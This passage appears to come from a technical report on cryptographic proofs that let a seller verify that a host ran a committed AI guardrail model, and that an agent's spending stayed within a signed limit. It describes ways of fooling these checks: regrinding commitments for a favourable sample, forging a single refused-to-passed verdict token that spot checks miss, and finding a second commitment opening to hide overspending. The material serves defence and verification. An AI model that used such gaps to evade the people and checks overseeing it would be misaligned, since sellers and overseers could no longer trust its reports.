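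Sable and FlashProve both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the result of a whole-number calculation doesn't depend on the order of the steps. The conversion changes the model. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its score on a broad exam falls from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve's version picks a different token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

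Solberg and Song disagree about how to handle the difference between the whole-number and floating-point versions of a model. Solberg wants hosts to serve the whole-number version, so that the proof covers the model people use. Song objects that commercial hosts run floating-point models and don't want to change them. If the two versions give different answers, an honest host can't prove its answer, so whether a proof appears would also reveal something about the hidden computation. Solberg's approach seems better for a guardrail, since its developer can measure the whole-number version's error rates before anyone relies on it. Song's is more realistic for a large company that already serves millions of people.

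A proof also depends on which weights the host committed to. If the guardrail's weights are public, the seller can compute the commitment itself and check that it matches Sable's. If the weights are secret, the seller needs someone it trusts to have tested the committed model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that even a valid proof doesn't establish how much computation went into an answer.

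### Proving only a sample

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, combines proofs with spot checks. The host runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. It then commits to this record and proves that a random sample of blocks is correct to within rounding error. The chance of catching a cheat in one attempt is again 1 − (1 − σ)^k, but σ is now the share of the computation that is wrong.

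The version that anyone can check needs far more than 60 samples because the host can try again. The sample comes from a hash of the host's commitment, so a dishonest host could keep making new commitments until it gets a favourable sample. If the shop's owner could do this with the 60 reruns, each attempt would have a 4.6% chance of success, and the owner would need about 22 attempts on average.

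Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and still wants the total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If half of the computation is wrong, each sampled block halves the chance of escaping, so this takes about 64 + 40 = 104 samples. FlashProve-Next uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in total. Catching smaller amounts of bad computation takes more:

| Bad computation that a host could get away with | Samples | Proving cost |
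|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

At the default setting, a host could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every reply, and the verifier might still accept. Song chose this threshold because the usual ways to save money affect far more than half. Switching to a smaller model, for instance, makes nearly every block wrong. The threshold is reasonable for a customer who worries about being charged for a better model than the one the host runs.

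It is much less use to the seller. If the guardrail writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, changing "refused" to "passed" alters only one token in 201. Song lists such small changes to the output among the explicit non-goals, provided that the host has paid for the full computation. The other non-goals are:

- a model that cuts its own reasoning short
- false results from outside tools
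- unusual cheats designed around the proof system's internal checks
- savings from ignoring parts of a long text that barely affect the answer

In one test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, which included altered weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. But proving a reply took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore has hosts commit to every reply but prove only about 1% of them, chosen at random, which keeps the extra computing roughly equal to the computing needed to serve the replies. A single forged verdict would then usually go undetected, because it would not be selected for proof and no one would check the threshold.

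### Proving one rule about one number

A proof can take very little time to produce if it covers only a simple rule. Gopalakrishna's gateway, released in August 2026, takes 6.2 milliseconds on one ordinary virtual processor to prove that a secret number is within a limit. The proof is 608 bytes, and the seller can check it in 1.0 milliseconds. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens took about 15,000 times as long to produce on a powerful GPU.

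Say the shop spent $900 and wants to show that it stayed within $1,000. It first commits to the amount by computing

C = vG + rH

where v is the amount, r is a secret random number, and G and H are public. In a toy version, G is 3, H is 7 and r is 25, so C is 2,700 + 175 = 2,875. The seller subtracts this from 1,000 × 3 and gets 125, which is a commitment to the unspent $100, since 100 × 3 − 25 × 7 is also 125. The seller can do this without learning either amount. The shop then proves that the number behind the new commitment lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. If it had spent $1,100, the difference would be −100, which the real system's arithmetic turns into an enormous number outside this range.

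The gateway also stops an agent from choosing its own limit. A separate team signs each rule, and the gateway checks the signature every time it uses the rule. Each proof includes a nonce and the number of the order it authorises, so an agent can't reuse an old proof for a new order. The system passed all eleven of Gopalakrishna's tests against attacks such as tampering, replay and forgery.

The proof still applies only to the value the shop commits to, which may be false. The method also suits the budget rule much better than the price-list rule, which the seller can't express as a comparison between numbers.

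Gopalakrishna proposes connecting the committed value to a real record by linking the proof to an enclave's attestation report. The link runs both ways, so nobody can replace the report or the proof with one from elsewhere. The team that signs the spending limit also signs the measurement of the program allowed to read the amount. After six checks, the seller would know that the amount is within the limit and that the approved program read it.

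Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation authority, so the tests cover the logic of the six checks but not the security of any real enclave. The link also makes the seller depend on hardware again, and the approved program could still read a false figure.

### Which assumptions replace trust in the hardware

Without the link to an enclave, none of these methods requires the seller to trust the shop's processor. They depend on other assumptions:

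| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Rerunning a sample of model outputs (Karvonen and colleagues) | The seller's own machine works correctly, the owner can't change the committed log, and cheating causes larger differences than rounding does |
| Sable (Solberg) | The hash function behaves like a random function |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Its hash functions behave like ideal random ones, and the commitment scheme built on them is sound |
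| NanoZK (Wang) | Discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Predicate gateway (Gopalakrishna) | Discrete logarithms are hard to compute, the hash function behaves like a random function, and nobody has compromised the gateway or the key that signs the rules |

In the toy commitment, the value 2,875 also fits an amount of $1,103 with a random number of −62, since 3,309 − 434 is 2,875. An owner who could find a second pair like this in the real system could spend $1,103 and still prove that the amount was within the limit. The real G and H are points on an elliptic curve, and finding a second pair means working out how many times to add G to itself to reach H. This is a discrete logarithm problem, which no known method can solve in reasonable time on today's computers.

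A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and Wang acknowledges that NanoZK would not be secure against one. Sable and FlashProve-Next use hash functions and error-correcting codes instead of discrete logarithms, but Song does not claim security against quantum attacks either.

These assumptions have become harder for outsiders to judge. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, after telling the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they have restricted access to the findings. People without access can't tell whether the findings affect any of the assumptions in the table. This is no reason to abandon proofs for attestation, which also depends on hashes and signatures, but a seller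 should prefer a proof system whose developers can replace its hash function and commitment scheme.

Software errors are probably a more immediate risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol is sound, but Solberg notes that they only tested the code that implements it. Song also used Lean for much of FlashProve-Next, but nobody has formally verified that the software building each proof's equations matches the mathematical description. If that software left out a necessary equation, a false proof could pass even if every cryptographic assumption held.

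A broken hash function could undermine proofs from every host at once, while an attestation key stolen from one machine can be traced to that machine and revoked. But developers can replace a hash function with a software update, whereas servers with deterministic memory encryption stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. A host that still has its inputs and weights can also make new proofs for old answers, if the seller kept hashes of the original inputs.
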